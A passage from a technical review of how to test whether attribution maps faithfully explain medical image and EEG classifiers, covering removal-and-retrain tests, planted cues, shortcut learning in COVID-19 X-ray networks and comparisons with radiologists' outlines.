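2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, say 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with other percentages, and train several networks for each to average out chance differences.

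If accuracy falls sharply, the map highlighted pixels with information that the remaining pixels couldn't replace. On three sets of photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking at every percentage of pixels removed. Averaging the squares of many noisy gradients, or taking their variance, did far better than random. Squaring the scores of a single map brought it slightly above random. If the scores are signed, squaring changes the ranking only by moving strongly negative pixels to the top, so part of the original failure came from how the ranking handled signs.

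ROAR assumes that the retrained network depends on the same evidence as the original, but this can fail, as with the X-ray marker. If a map correctly highlights the marker, step 2 erases it from every film. The new network learns to recognise pneumonia from the lungs instead, and may be nearly as accurate as before. The map gets a poor score even though it was right about the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one and that accuracy may not fall until all redundant inputs are removed. They suggest looking for a sudden drop at higher percentages, but a drop after both the marker and the lungs have been removed wouldn't show which of them the original network used.

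They are more confident when accuracy falls, arguing that the removed pixels were then very likely informative to the original network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives good reasons to doubt this too. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. Yet in 76 of 81 comparisons, blurred maps led to lower accuracy after retraining, which counts as a better result. Replacing each score with the largest one nearby had the same effect in 74 of 81.

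The likely reason is that a network can easily fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours but can't fill in a large hole. Song and colleagues demonstrate this with photographs of birds and two kinds of random deletion, neither of which uses a network.

| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
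| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A comparison that includes a coarse method such as Grad-CAM may therefore favour it only because its maps are blurry. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found signs of this on small photographs. Grad-CAM did slightly better in ROAR than the paper's own, sharper method, but smoothing the sharper maps made the results similar.

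The deleted area can also reveal the label. If a map traces the outline of a bird and the tester fills that outline with grey, the retrained network can identify the bird from the shape of the hole. The same risk applies to EEG. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) adapted ROAR by averaging the maps for each facial emotion across a group of participants, then suppressing the features with the highest average. If recordings of different emotions lose different features, the retrained network can recognise the emotion from what is missing. An average map also can't show whether the map of any one recording was right.

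### Filling holes from neighbouring pixels

ROAD (remove and debias), which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. A missing pixel between neighbours with values of 100 and 104 becomes about 102. Where many adjoining pixels are missing, the software solves for all of them together, so brightness changes smoothly across the filled area. The result looks less artificial than a grey square and hides the edge of the deleted area, so the tester can usually use the original network without retraining it.

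The method assumes that neighbouring values can provide a neutral filling. If a map highlights only the centre of a dark nucleus, the nucleus's dark rim will fill the hole and restore most of the evidence, so the map looks unfaithful even if it is faithful. In a large hole, the filling is smoother than real tissue, and the network may react to the missing texture, which can make an unfaithful map look faithful. On an EEG trace, averaging from both sides would replace a deleted spindle with a nearly straight line.

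ROAD doesn't remove the advantage of blurry maps either. When Song and colleagues repeated their comparison using ROAD, blurring the maps improved the result in 78 of 81 cases.

### Four replacements on breast MRI

In September 2026, Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the filling matters on medical scans. Their transformer classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They tested seven attribution methods on 116 scans, with four ways of removing a patch. Three of the ways change the patch's brightness. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the patch at all, much like taking a patch out of a MIL bag. The table shows some of the deletion scores, where lower is better.

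| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (10 standard deviations below the mean) | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White (10 standard deviations above the mean) | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

(Gradient Attention Rollout is a version of attention rollout that uses gradients to make the map specific to a class.)

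Under black masking, Grad-CAM beat a random order by only 0.008, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Under attention masking, the gap was 0.176. Grad-CAM's score hardly changed between the two, so the gap widened almost entirely because the random order's score changed. No real scan contains values as extreme as the black patches. If a few of them are enough to stop the network from recognizing the image, its confidence falls at once whichever patches the tester picks, and every method gets nearly the same curve. The scores fit this explanation, since all the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358 with black masking. That is close to the average of one third that a network would give three classes if it responded to every masked scan in the same way.

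Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. This is true of HiResCAM, which did slightly worse than random under black masking and clearly better under attention masking. But Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had the two lowest scores under all four replacements, and the differences between them were too small to rank them. The claim that methods perform about as badly as random under any extreme value fits black masking better than white masking, where Grad-CAM still had a clear lead.

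They also warn that deletion tests can penalise maps that are the same for every class. Suppose three patches add 3, −2 and 1 to the logit for "malignant". A class-specific map ranks them 3, 1, −2, because it puts evidence against the class last. Deleting them in that order takes the logit from 2 to −1, −2 and 0. A class-agnostic map, which shows only how influential each patch is, ranks them 3, −2, 1, and the logit goes from 2 to −1, 1 and 0. The class-agnostic map gets a worse deletion score, although it correctly ranks the patches by influence.

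To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging their maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 of plain attention from the last layer. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from using class information. Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that averaging is the best way to remove this information, and it may also have damaged Grad-CAM's maps in other ways. The class-specific comparison is the relevant one for a doctor who wants to know why the network chose "malignant".

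The classifier was only 57% accurate. As with patch flipping, low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, but a more accurate network might rely on smaller areas and produce a different ranking.

### A chest X-ray benchmark and a lung CT study

Some studies with "faithfulness" in their titles mostly measure localization. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, analysed 1,528 integrated gradients maps from three networks trained on VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with boxes that radiologists drew around abnormalities. They mainly scored localization, meaning how well the maps overlap with these boxes, and deleted highlighted areas only as an additional check. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) avoids confusing the two by reporting overlap and removal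 scores separately.

The benchmark is more useful as a warning about plausible maps. Even for correct predictions, at most about 15% of a map's total score fell inside the boxes. When a network predicted the wrong finding, its map still overlapped with real abnormalities more than expected by chance. A hospital reviewer who saw diseased tissue highlighted could easily mistake the wrong diagnosis for a correct one. One of the three networks, DenseNet-121, also narrowly failed a weight randomisation test, with a correlation of 0.512 between its maps before and after randomisation. This is another reason not to treat its overlap scores as evidence of what it uses.

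*Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) includes a removal test alongside measures of localization and consistency. It compares Grad-CAM on lung cancer CT images across four convolutional networks and one transformer. Panboonyuen reports that Grad-CAM highlighted tumours well in most of the convolutional networks but was much less faithful for the transformer. He attributes the lower faithfulness to how transformers combine information from distant parts of an image.

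That seems to conflict with the breast MRI study, where Grad-CAM was among the best methods for a transformer. The results can both be true, because the lung CT preprint compares networks, while the MRI study compares methods on a single network. Removal scores are also harder to compare across networks. If a network is robust to missing patches, its confidence falls more slowly, so its deletion score looks worse even if its map is equally good. The comparison is fair only if each network's score is measured against the score for removing patches in random order on the same network. The preprint is therefore weak evidence that Grad-CAM works poorly on transformers.

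### When the edit itself lowers the score

The main objection to removal tests is that the score may fall because the edited input looks unnatural, rather than because evidence the network uses was removed. No method of filling in the removed part avoids this problem completely, but some reduce it considerably.

| Replacement | What it improves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average or darkest value of the image | Brightness stays within the normal range | Sharp edges and flat areas remain |
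| Blur | No sharp edges | Large features survive, so little may be removed |
| Average of neighbouring pixels | Blends into the surroundings | May restore the evidence, or leave a large area too smooth |
| The same region or stretch of signal from another real recording | Natural texture and rhythm | The joins may not match, and the new piece may bring evidence of its own |
| Leaving the patch out | Nothing artificial takes its place | Only works in networks that accept missing patches, and very small remainders are unusual too |

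For slides and transformers, leaving patches out is usually the best choice. An ordinary convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, so the tester has to fill the removed area. The engineer's healthy-looking lung worked well for the X-ray because it removed the signs of pneumonia and left an ordinary-looking X-ray. Generative models can fill the area automatically, but the result also depends on what the generative model treats as normal.

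Scattered random pixels are too easy a comparison for a blurry map, as the experiment with rectangles showed. A fairer control is to delete an area of the same size and shape in the wrong place, for example by using another patient's map. Both edits then leave similar holes, so a larger fall in the model's score with the patient's own map is more likely to reflect the evidence removed.

Researchers can also repeat the test with several replacements for the removed pixels, since each distorts the image differently. On the breast scans, the same two methods performed best with all four replacements, which is stronger evidence for them than any one of those results alone.

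## Simulated signals, planted cues and real shortcuts

When a network's score falls in a removal test, the edit may have removed the evidence or made the image look unnatural. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by making their own data and planting the only feature that separates the classes. They then know where a correct map should be bright, and can score a map without editing the input.

The correct attribution is seldom known for real recordings. *Quantifying Spatial Domain Explanations in BCI using Earth Mover's Distance* (Rajpura, Cecotti and Meena, 2024) used Grad-CAM to find the 21 most relevant electrodes for networks that distinguish left-hand from right-hand movements, and compared them with 21 electrodes near the motor cortex. The two sets differed, but a comparison with textbook knowledge can't show why. The networks may have used eye movements or useful brain activity elsewhere,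 or Grad-CAM may have marked the wrong electrodes.

A planted feature is a fair reference for judging an attribution map only if the network has learned it. Suppose a researcher adds a faint 12 Hz burst to half of a set of recordings, and that half also contains more mains hum. A network can separate the classes by the hum alone. If it does, a map that does not highlight the burst is correct, but the test would count it as wrong. High accuracy rules this out only if nothing else differs between the classes. Otherwise the researcher has to add the feature to new recordings and check that the prediction changes.

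### Simulated EEG

*An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, 2023) simulated one-second recordings with the SEREEGA toolbox, which places a source at a chosen point in a model of the head, gives it a waveform and calculates the voltage at each of 62 electrodes. Other sources, scattered at random over the brain, add noise. The researchers trained a convolutional network on each of three tasks, at five noise levels.

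| Task | What separates the classes | Accuracy, least noise | Accuracy, most noise | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Four brief waves that differ in time, sign or source | 99.5% | 73.7% | 25% |
| Frequency | Bursts in four bands between 3 and 58 Hz | 98.0% | 42.0% | 25% |
| Scalp position | A source in the left or the right hemisphere | 99.0% | 71.7% | 50% |

Only the planted signal differs between the classes, so these accuracies show that the networks learned at least part of it. The evidence is weakest for frequency at the highest noise level, where the noise has about 200 times the signal's power.

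For timing and frequency, the researchers mainly measured the share of a map's total relevance that fell inside the true signal. For scalp position, they measured how closely the map's pattern matched the true pattern, because the skull spreads every source over all the electrodes. They also repeated the randomisation tests with random weights and with shuffled labels. The table covers eight of the twelve methods.

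| Method | Finding the time of a brief wave | Finding the scalp pattern | Change after randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, LRP, gradient times input | Best | Good | Large |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Best, with ScoreCAM | Large |
| ScoreCAM | Poor | Best, with Grad-CAM | Often too small |
| Grad-CAM++ | Worst | Good | Too small |
| Plain gradient | Good | Good | Too small |
| Guided backpropagation | Good | Poor | Too small |

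(Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the feature maps with higher derivatives.)

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal recommend DeepLIFT or LRP. The plain gradient was the most common choice in the 33 EEG studies they reviewed, so its failure on randomisation matters in practice. The removal tests on brain-computer interfaces also favoured DeepLIFT and LRP, though for a different reason. But the results of the three leading methods are not independent, because LRP and gradient times input are nearly identical in a ReLU network like this one.

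Grad-CAM's coarse grid makes its timing poor. The same coarseness may partly explain its advantage on the scalp, since the true pattern is smooth and a smooth map resembles it. A network could distinguish left from right using a few electrodes, and a faithful map would then be patchier than the reference. Grad-CAM also deteriorated faster than the other methods as the noise increased. The networks alone can't explain this, because all the methods were applied to the same networks.

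In the frequency task, the reference marks when the burst occurred, not its frequency, so a map gets a full score for highlighting a 10 Hz burst even if nobody could tell from the map that 10 Hz mattered. The bursts also fill about half of each recording, so a map that gave every sample the same score would put about half of its relevance in the right place, close to the study's threshold of 0.55 for good sensitivity. For the brief waves, such a map would score only about 0.05 to 0.1, so the timing results are much stronger evidence.

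Simulated EEG also lacks the blinks, muscle activity and electrode faults found in real recordings. A method that finds a planted wave in simulated data could still give a misleading map when several real signals overlap.

### Shapes hidden in noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, planted T-shaped and L-shaped figures in images of 64 × 64 pixels. They built four tasks:

- A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
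- The same shapes in the same places, multiplied with the background.
- A T or an L in any position, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- Both shapes in every image. One class has two bright or two dark shapes, and the other has one of each.

The background was independent noise at every pixel, smoothed noise, or an ordinary photograph. Each dataset had 40,000 images. The team set the contrast of the shapes so that the networks averaged at least 80% accuracy, and scored only maps of correctly classified images.

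They compared sixteen attribution methods with four controls that don't use the network: two edge detectors, a map of random numbers and the image itself. Several methods often failed to beat these controls clearly. On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, outperformed nearly every method for moving shapes and for pairs of shapes. No method was best in every test. Networks with similar accuracy could also have very different maps, and a user who saw only one network would not notice this.

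The Laplace filter benefits from the smoothed noise, which has few sharp edges of its own, so almost all the edges in the image belong to the planted shape. The filter would do worse on a slide or an X-ray, which has edges everywhere. Clark and colleagues also acknowledge that the moving shapes stand out unusually well. The comparison still shows that a map can score well on this benchmark without containing any information about the network.

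### When the network really uses the background

Smoothing makes neighbouring background pixels similar, so a pixel next to the shape can act as a suppressor, like the electrode that recorded only the heartbeat. Suppose a pixel inside the T has a value of 5, with 2 from the shape and 3 from the background. Its neighbour outside the T has only the background value of 3. A network that subtracts the neighbour gets a score of 5 − 3 = 2, the shape's contribution.

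Gradient times input assigns 5 to the pixel in the T and −3 to its neighbour. One of the benchmark's measures is the share of the absolute attribution that falls inside the shape:

5 / (5 + 3) = 0.63

A drawing of the T would score 1 even if nobody ran the network. But this network uses the neighbour, so the benchmark penalises a map that correctly shows this.

Clark and colleagues defend this choice with much the same definition of importance as Wilming and colleagues. That definition suits a search for signs of disease better than an audit of the model. Clark and colleagues also warn that a map of suppressors could lead people to mistrust a sound model.

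Their task with pairs of shapes also shows that importance is hard to define by association with the label. The brightness of the T alone gives no information about the class and helps only in combination with the L. A suppressor also helps only in combination with other features. The benchmark counts the T as important because the researchers used it to define the classes, and the suppressor as unimportant because they generated it as background. In a real X-ray, nobody could distinguish such features from suppressors just by checking which pixels predict the label on their own.

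Most methods scored worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressors. If they are right, part of the drop may come from maps that correctly showed the networks using the background. Independent noise is a fairer test of the methods, because background pixels there can't help cancel the noise in the shape. But a network that is only 86% accurate may still have learned some accidental patterns in the background, and a faithful map would show them. To tell whether the map is wrong or the network really uses the background, the benchmark would need to change the highlighted background pixels and measure whether the output changes.

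### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, moved this approach to medical images. They took MRI slices from about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five white spots to each, similar to the small lesions that appear in ageing brains. All the spots in a slice were either round or irregular, and the network had to say which. The researchers defined shape by compactness, which for an area A and a perimeter p is

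4πA / p²

A circle has a compactness of 1, and a strip ten times as long as it is wide has 0.26. Round spots had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4.

The researchers started with versions of VGG-16 that had learned either to classify ordinary photographs or to recognise a person's sex from an MRI slice. They retrained different numbers of layers to recognise the spots, then applied seven attribution methods to the resulting networks. To score a map, they counted the pixels in all the spots of a slice, took the same number of top-ranked pixels from the map and calculated the share that lay inside a spot.

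The comparison covered only the 2,371 slices that every network classified correctly. Even so, networks that were more than 90% accurate produced some very good maps and some very poor ones. Oliveira and colleagues see this as a serious risk for anyone who reads a single patient's map.

Part of the spread may arise because all the spots in a slice have the same type, so a network needs to use only one of them. If a slice has four spots of equal size and the network uses one, a faithful map may score as little as 0.25, since the other three-quarters of the top-ranked pixels can fall outside the spots. Erasing the spots one at a time would show how many the network needs.

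Pretraining on photographs gave higher accuracy but not better maps. Among networks of similar accuracy, those pretrained on MRI had better maps for every attribution method. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that leftover features for objects such as cats and dogs disturb the maps. Alternatively, the networks pretrained on photographs may really have used more of the surrounding tissue. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, because they measure how well the maps match the spots, not how the network responds when the image is edited.

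### Text, blur and pen marks on slides

Researchers can also plant a shortcut in real images and check whether a map reveals it. Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024) did this in *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, using CAMELYON16, the public set of 399 lymph node slides. They altered patches by printing the words "Clever Hans" on them, blurring them, or drawing a red line across them like a pen mark. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) They altered only slides with metastases, so a network could use the alterations as a shortcut.

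In one series, the team varied the share of marked patches from none to all in every slide with a metastasis. In another, they varied the share of marked slides and marked about half of the patches on each. They trained an attention MIL model for each setting.

To check that the models used the marks, Albuquerque and colleagues first measured accuracy on test slides with the same marks. With few exceptions, the AUC rose as the marks became more common. They then ran the models on each test slide with and without the marks and kept only the slides for which the prediction changed. The second check is stronger because it shows, for each slide kept, that the marks affected the prediction.

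A patch counted as highlighted if its attention weight was in the slide's top 20%. A slide counted as a success if marked patches were more common among its highlighted patches than on the slide as a whole. As the marks became more common, successes increased and the attention maps with and without marks became less alike. The maps generally highlighted the marks, but less reliably for some kinds of mark than for others.

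The passing criterion is lenient. On a slide with 1,000 patches, half of them marked, 101 marked patches among the top 200 are enough. A random ranking would pass on nearly half of such slides. The main weakness of attention maps is that an attention weight can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. The test couldn't reveal this weakness because every mark was evidence for metastasis.

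Blur destroys information as well as adding a cue. Albuquerque and colleagues found that it changed the attention weights a lot, and suspect that the network couldn't extract much from blurred patches. If so, the change in attention is weak evidence that the network treats blur as a sign of cancer.

The team also tested a natural cue, variation in the size of cell nuclei, which is greater in cancer cells than in normal lymph node cells. They removed patches with large nuclei from the slides with metastases until the two classes had similar variation. The AUC fell further than when they removed the same number of patches at random. This suggests that the model relied on those patches, but not necessarily on the size of the nuclei, because patches with large nuclei are also likely to contain the tumour.

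### A cue that nobody suspects

Unlike Albuquerque and colleagues, a hospital usually doesn't know which mark to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations can alert users to a spurious cue they aren't already looking for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. The training images for one class had a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

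They measured each network's reliance on a cue directly. They took images that the network did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue and counted how many moved into that class:

spurious score = P(network predicts class j with the cue | it predicts another class without it)

If adding the tag to 100 X-rays from other age groups makes the network label 90 of them "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. A network with a score above 0.85 counted as using the cue. A normal network had to score below 0.1 for every cue and class.

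The researchers then added the tag to images, computed attribution maps and compared them with an ideal map that marks only the tag. They scored each comparison with the structural similarity index, on which 1 is a perfect match. A useful method should score high for a network that uses the tag and low for one that ignores it.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
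|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it. But they also resembled the ideal map fairly closely when the network ignored the tag, and for dogs the plain gradient scored higher in that case. A reviewer who saw a bright tag could easily reject a sound network. The small gaps between the networks are more informative than the absolute values, which are hard to interpret because this index also rises when two maps are empty in the same places.

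A network's reliance on a blurred background was even harder to detect. None of the attribution methods reliably showed it, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

To simulate an unknown cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of a normal network and a tag-using network on images without the tag. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. They conclude that the maps would not alert a user. This seems right for guided backpropagation, but by their own rule of thumb a value below 0.4 means only weak similarity, so the other maps did differ. It is unclear whether a user could act on that difference, because two normal networks may also have different maps, and a hospital normally has only one network to inspect.

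Images without the cue are also an especially hard case. If a tag is common enough to become a shortcut, a reviewer who inspects many images will probably see it in some of them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It also compares explanations from networks that use a cue with those from networks that don't.

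In one study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use. When the network relied on a planted cue, participants who saw only its predictions gave a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had told them about possible cues. The maps seem to have made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. The median fell to 2 only among participants who had been told about possible cues and used TCAV, a method that tests whether a concept chosen by the user affects the prediction.

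Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users who suspect a visible cue to compute maps on images that contain it, for the class it would favour. Given the false alarms, a sensible next step is to repeat the spurious-score experiment on the suspected cue, which requires no map.

### How COVID-19 classifiers recognised the hospital

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that recognised COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) and found that they relied heavily on shortcuts. This was almost inevitable because the 408 positive training images came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single hospital in the United States. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the letter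 marking the patient's left or right side, predicted the label perfectly.

When the researchers tested the networks on X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. This showed that something they had learned did not transfer, but not what it was. Attribution maps suggested candidates, as they sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart.

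The team then trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and the reverse. The networks altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the image borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to their new class. Because so many features changed at once, this result couldn't show which one had changed the prediction. Further experiments tested the possibilities one at a time.

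| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The networks use side markers | Swap the markers of a positive and a negative image | Predictions moved towards the class that the new marker came from, and by more than after swapping random areas of the same size |
| The networks use the patient's position | Move the collarbone area to the top edge of the image | The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose |
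| The networks are too complex | Train simpler models | The loss on outside data was no smaller |
| Some Spanish patients had COVID-19 without visible signs | Count only images where a radiologist saw signs of it | The loss remained |

The marker swap is the most convincing of these because it changes little else in the image, and swapping random areas controls for the effect of the edit itself.

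DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. The exact share is uncertain, but they give a good reason to think that even the performance on external data was partly misleading. External data can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. Networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well in both collections, so if either is related to COVID-19 in both, a network that uses it will also perform well on the external data. Patient position also differed between positive and negative images in both collections.

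Some shortcuts have no specific location that an attribution map could mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative images in COVIDx, a popular public collection, differed in sharpness and contrast. The study used networks designed to detect one particular shortcut, rather than heatmaps, and checked whether they could separate the classes better than chance. Three collections curated by medical professionals showed no such difference. Because the method tests the data rather than a particular classifier, it can show that a shortcut is available but not that a given network uses it.

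*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues, 2020) likewise uses explanation methods to deal with biases, in this case on pathology images. A suspicious heatmap of tissue needs the same follow-up as one of an X-ray. If a map highlights pen marks, for example, an engineer can add a pen mark to benign tissue and see whether the cancer score rises. The suspicion that an HPV model recognises tonsil tissue has not yet been tested in this way.

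### Shortcuts inherited from a pretrained model

Many medical classifiers, like the slide models with a frozen encoder, are small networks trained on the output of a large pretrained model. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) shows that the pretrained model can already rely on a shortcut, which every classifier built on it may then inherit.

They trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a pretrained model for medical images. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative cases, was 88.6%. It correctly classified every image from the American hospital, all of which were negative. Among the images from the mixed online collection, it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19. A user could not have seen this failure in the overall accuracy, or calculated the 40% without knowing where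 each image came from.

A method called BiLRP can look for such a problem without labels or information about the source. It explains why the pretrained model treats two images as similar, by dividing the similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image. Suppose the model describes each image with a single number, twice the amount of printed text plus the amount of diseased lung, and multiplies the two numbers to measure similarity. If both images have 2 units of text and 1 of diseased lung, each gets 4 + 1 = 5, and the similarity is 25. BiLRP divides it as follows:

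| | Text in image B | Lung in image B |
|---|---|---|
| Text in image A | 16 | 4 |
| Lung in image A | 4 | 1 |

Kauffmann and colleagues found that when a model compared pairs of real COVID-19 X-rays, most of the similarity came from matching the printed annotations.

They link the 40% false alarms to this reliance on text. That is plausible, since both positive and negative images in the online collection can carry annotations. But a classifier that recognised the collection by some other feature, such as cropping or contrast, could also produce these false alarms. Erasing the annotations from the X-rays and rerunning the classifier would test the link directly.

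Their more direct evidence comes from photographs of trucks. BiLRP showed that CLIP, a general model of the same type, matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the image. When the researchers inserted the logo into every test image, so that it no longer distinguished the classes, the accuracy of a truck classifier fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The drop confirms that the logo affected predictions but accounted for only a modest part of the classifier's success.

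Another experiment used a simple model that detects defects in photographs of factory products and had an F1 score of 0.92. Its pixel maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but also some of the background, which only hinted at a shortcut. Kauffmann and colleagues then broke the explanation down by frequency as well as by pixel, much as an EEG trace can be described as a sum of waves. They found that the background contribution came mainly from very fine detail. To test whether the model relied on this detail, they shrank the images with a better method that removes it. The share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the images had improved.

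## Agreement with experts' outlines and effects on clinicians

Most studies that use real patients' images score localization by comparing the attribution map with a radiologist's outline of the disease. This score means little without the score of an uninformative map for comparison.

### Hits, overlap and chance

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline. If a lesion covers 5% of the image, a pixel picked at random hits it 5% of the time. Some testers also accept near misses, which raises the chance of a random hit. A 5 mm margin around a round lesion 10 mm across makes the target 20 mm across, with four times the area.

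Overlap measures compare whole regions. The tester keeps the part of the map above some threshold and calculates the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both regions / area inside at least one of them

If the outline and the bright part of the map each cover a tenth of the image and are placed independently, they share about 1% of the image and together cover 19%, so the IoU expected by chance is about 0.05. A bright part much larger than the outline also limits the IoU. If it is three times the size of the outline, the IoU can't exceed 0.33, even when the outline lies entirely inside it.

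Position, like size, can produce lucky hits, because many findings occur in the same place in every patient. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around the bright part of each map and compared it with boxes of the same size that were shifted, placed at random or fixed at the centre of the X-ray. For an enlarged heart, a fixed box met the loosest criterion every time. Grad-CAM reliably beat the moved boxes on three or four of the other seven findings, depending on the measure of overlap. Its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), did so on two.

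The test is strict because each map must beat the best of three moved boxes, but it can be passed. On a second collection, radiologists' own outlines beat their moved copies on four to seven of seven or eight findings, while the two map methods passed on only two or three.

The threshold also affects measured overlap. When Qiu raised it from 50% to 70% of the map's range, the share of CAM boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 rose from 53% to 59%, a larger difference than that between CAM and Grad-CAM at the original threshold. The share with an IoU of at least 0.5 fell from 14% to 7%. A ranking of methods by overlap may therefore depend on the threshold, which is unrelated to the network.

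### Seven methods against radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM (a variant without gradients), integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion on X-rays from CheXpert. Two radiologists outlined ten findings to provide the reference. Three others independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, and their agreement with the reference became the human benchmark for the methods' scores.

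All seven methods did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 was generally the best, so the detailed comparison uses it.

| | Overlap (IoU) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap to the radiologists | 24.0% lower | 29.4% lower |
| Findings where Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Largest gap, lung lesions | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |
| Findings where Grad-CAM was significantly better | 2 of 10 | None |

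A network's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well its maps located findings. For support devices, such as pacemakers and breathing tubes, the network's AUC was 0.969, but the map's peak fell on the device only 35.5% of the time.

Size and shape explain part of the gap. The IoU was about 0.57 higher for the largest examples of a finding than for the smallest. It was 0.43 lower for the most elongated examples than for the most compact, and 0.26 lower for the least rectangular than for the most rectangular. The number of separate areas had no clear effect. Saporta and colleagues suspect that the cause is Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which has 14 × 14 cells for an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell is more than 140 pixels across, so the peak can easily land beside a thin tube that runs through the same cell.

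The two findings where Grad-CAM did better were atelectasis and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For consolidation its IoU was more than twice the radiologists', but it had no such lead in hit rate, so it probably wasn't better at locating the disease. Qiu found that the three benchmark radiologists drew smaller outlines than the two reference radiologists, with a median of 68% of the area. Grad-CAM's broad, blurry regions may therefore have matched the larger reference outlines better.

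Overlap also rose with the network's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.285 over all findings. Saporta and colleagues suggest that maps may be safer to use when the network makes a confident positive prediction. However, part of the correlation arises because, in this analysis, they blanked every map whose predicted probability was below a cutoff, which gave any finding the network missed an IoU of zero. When they looked at hit rates on X-rays that contained the finding, confidence was related to localization for only four of the ten findings.

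*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) repeated the comparison with a network trained at another hospital. Grad-CAM hit 57.5% of the findings, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. The hit rate for a transformer was 38.1%.

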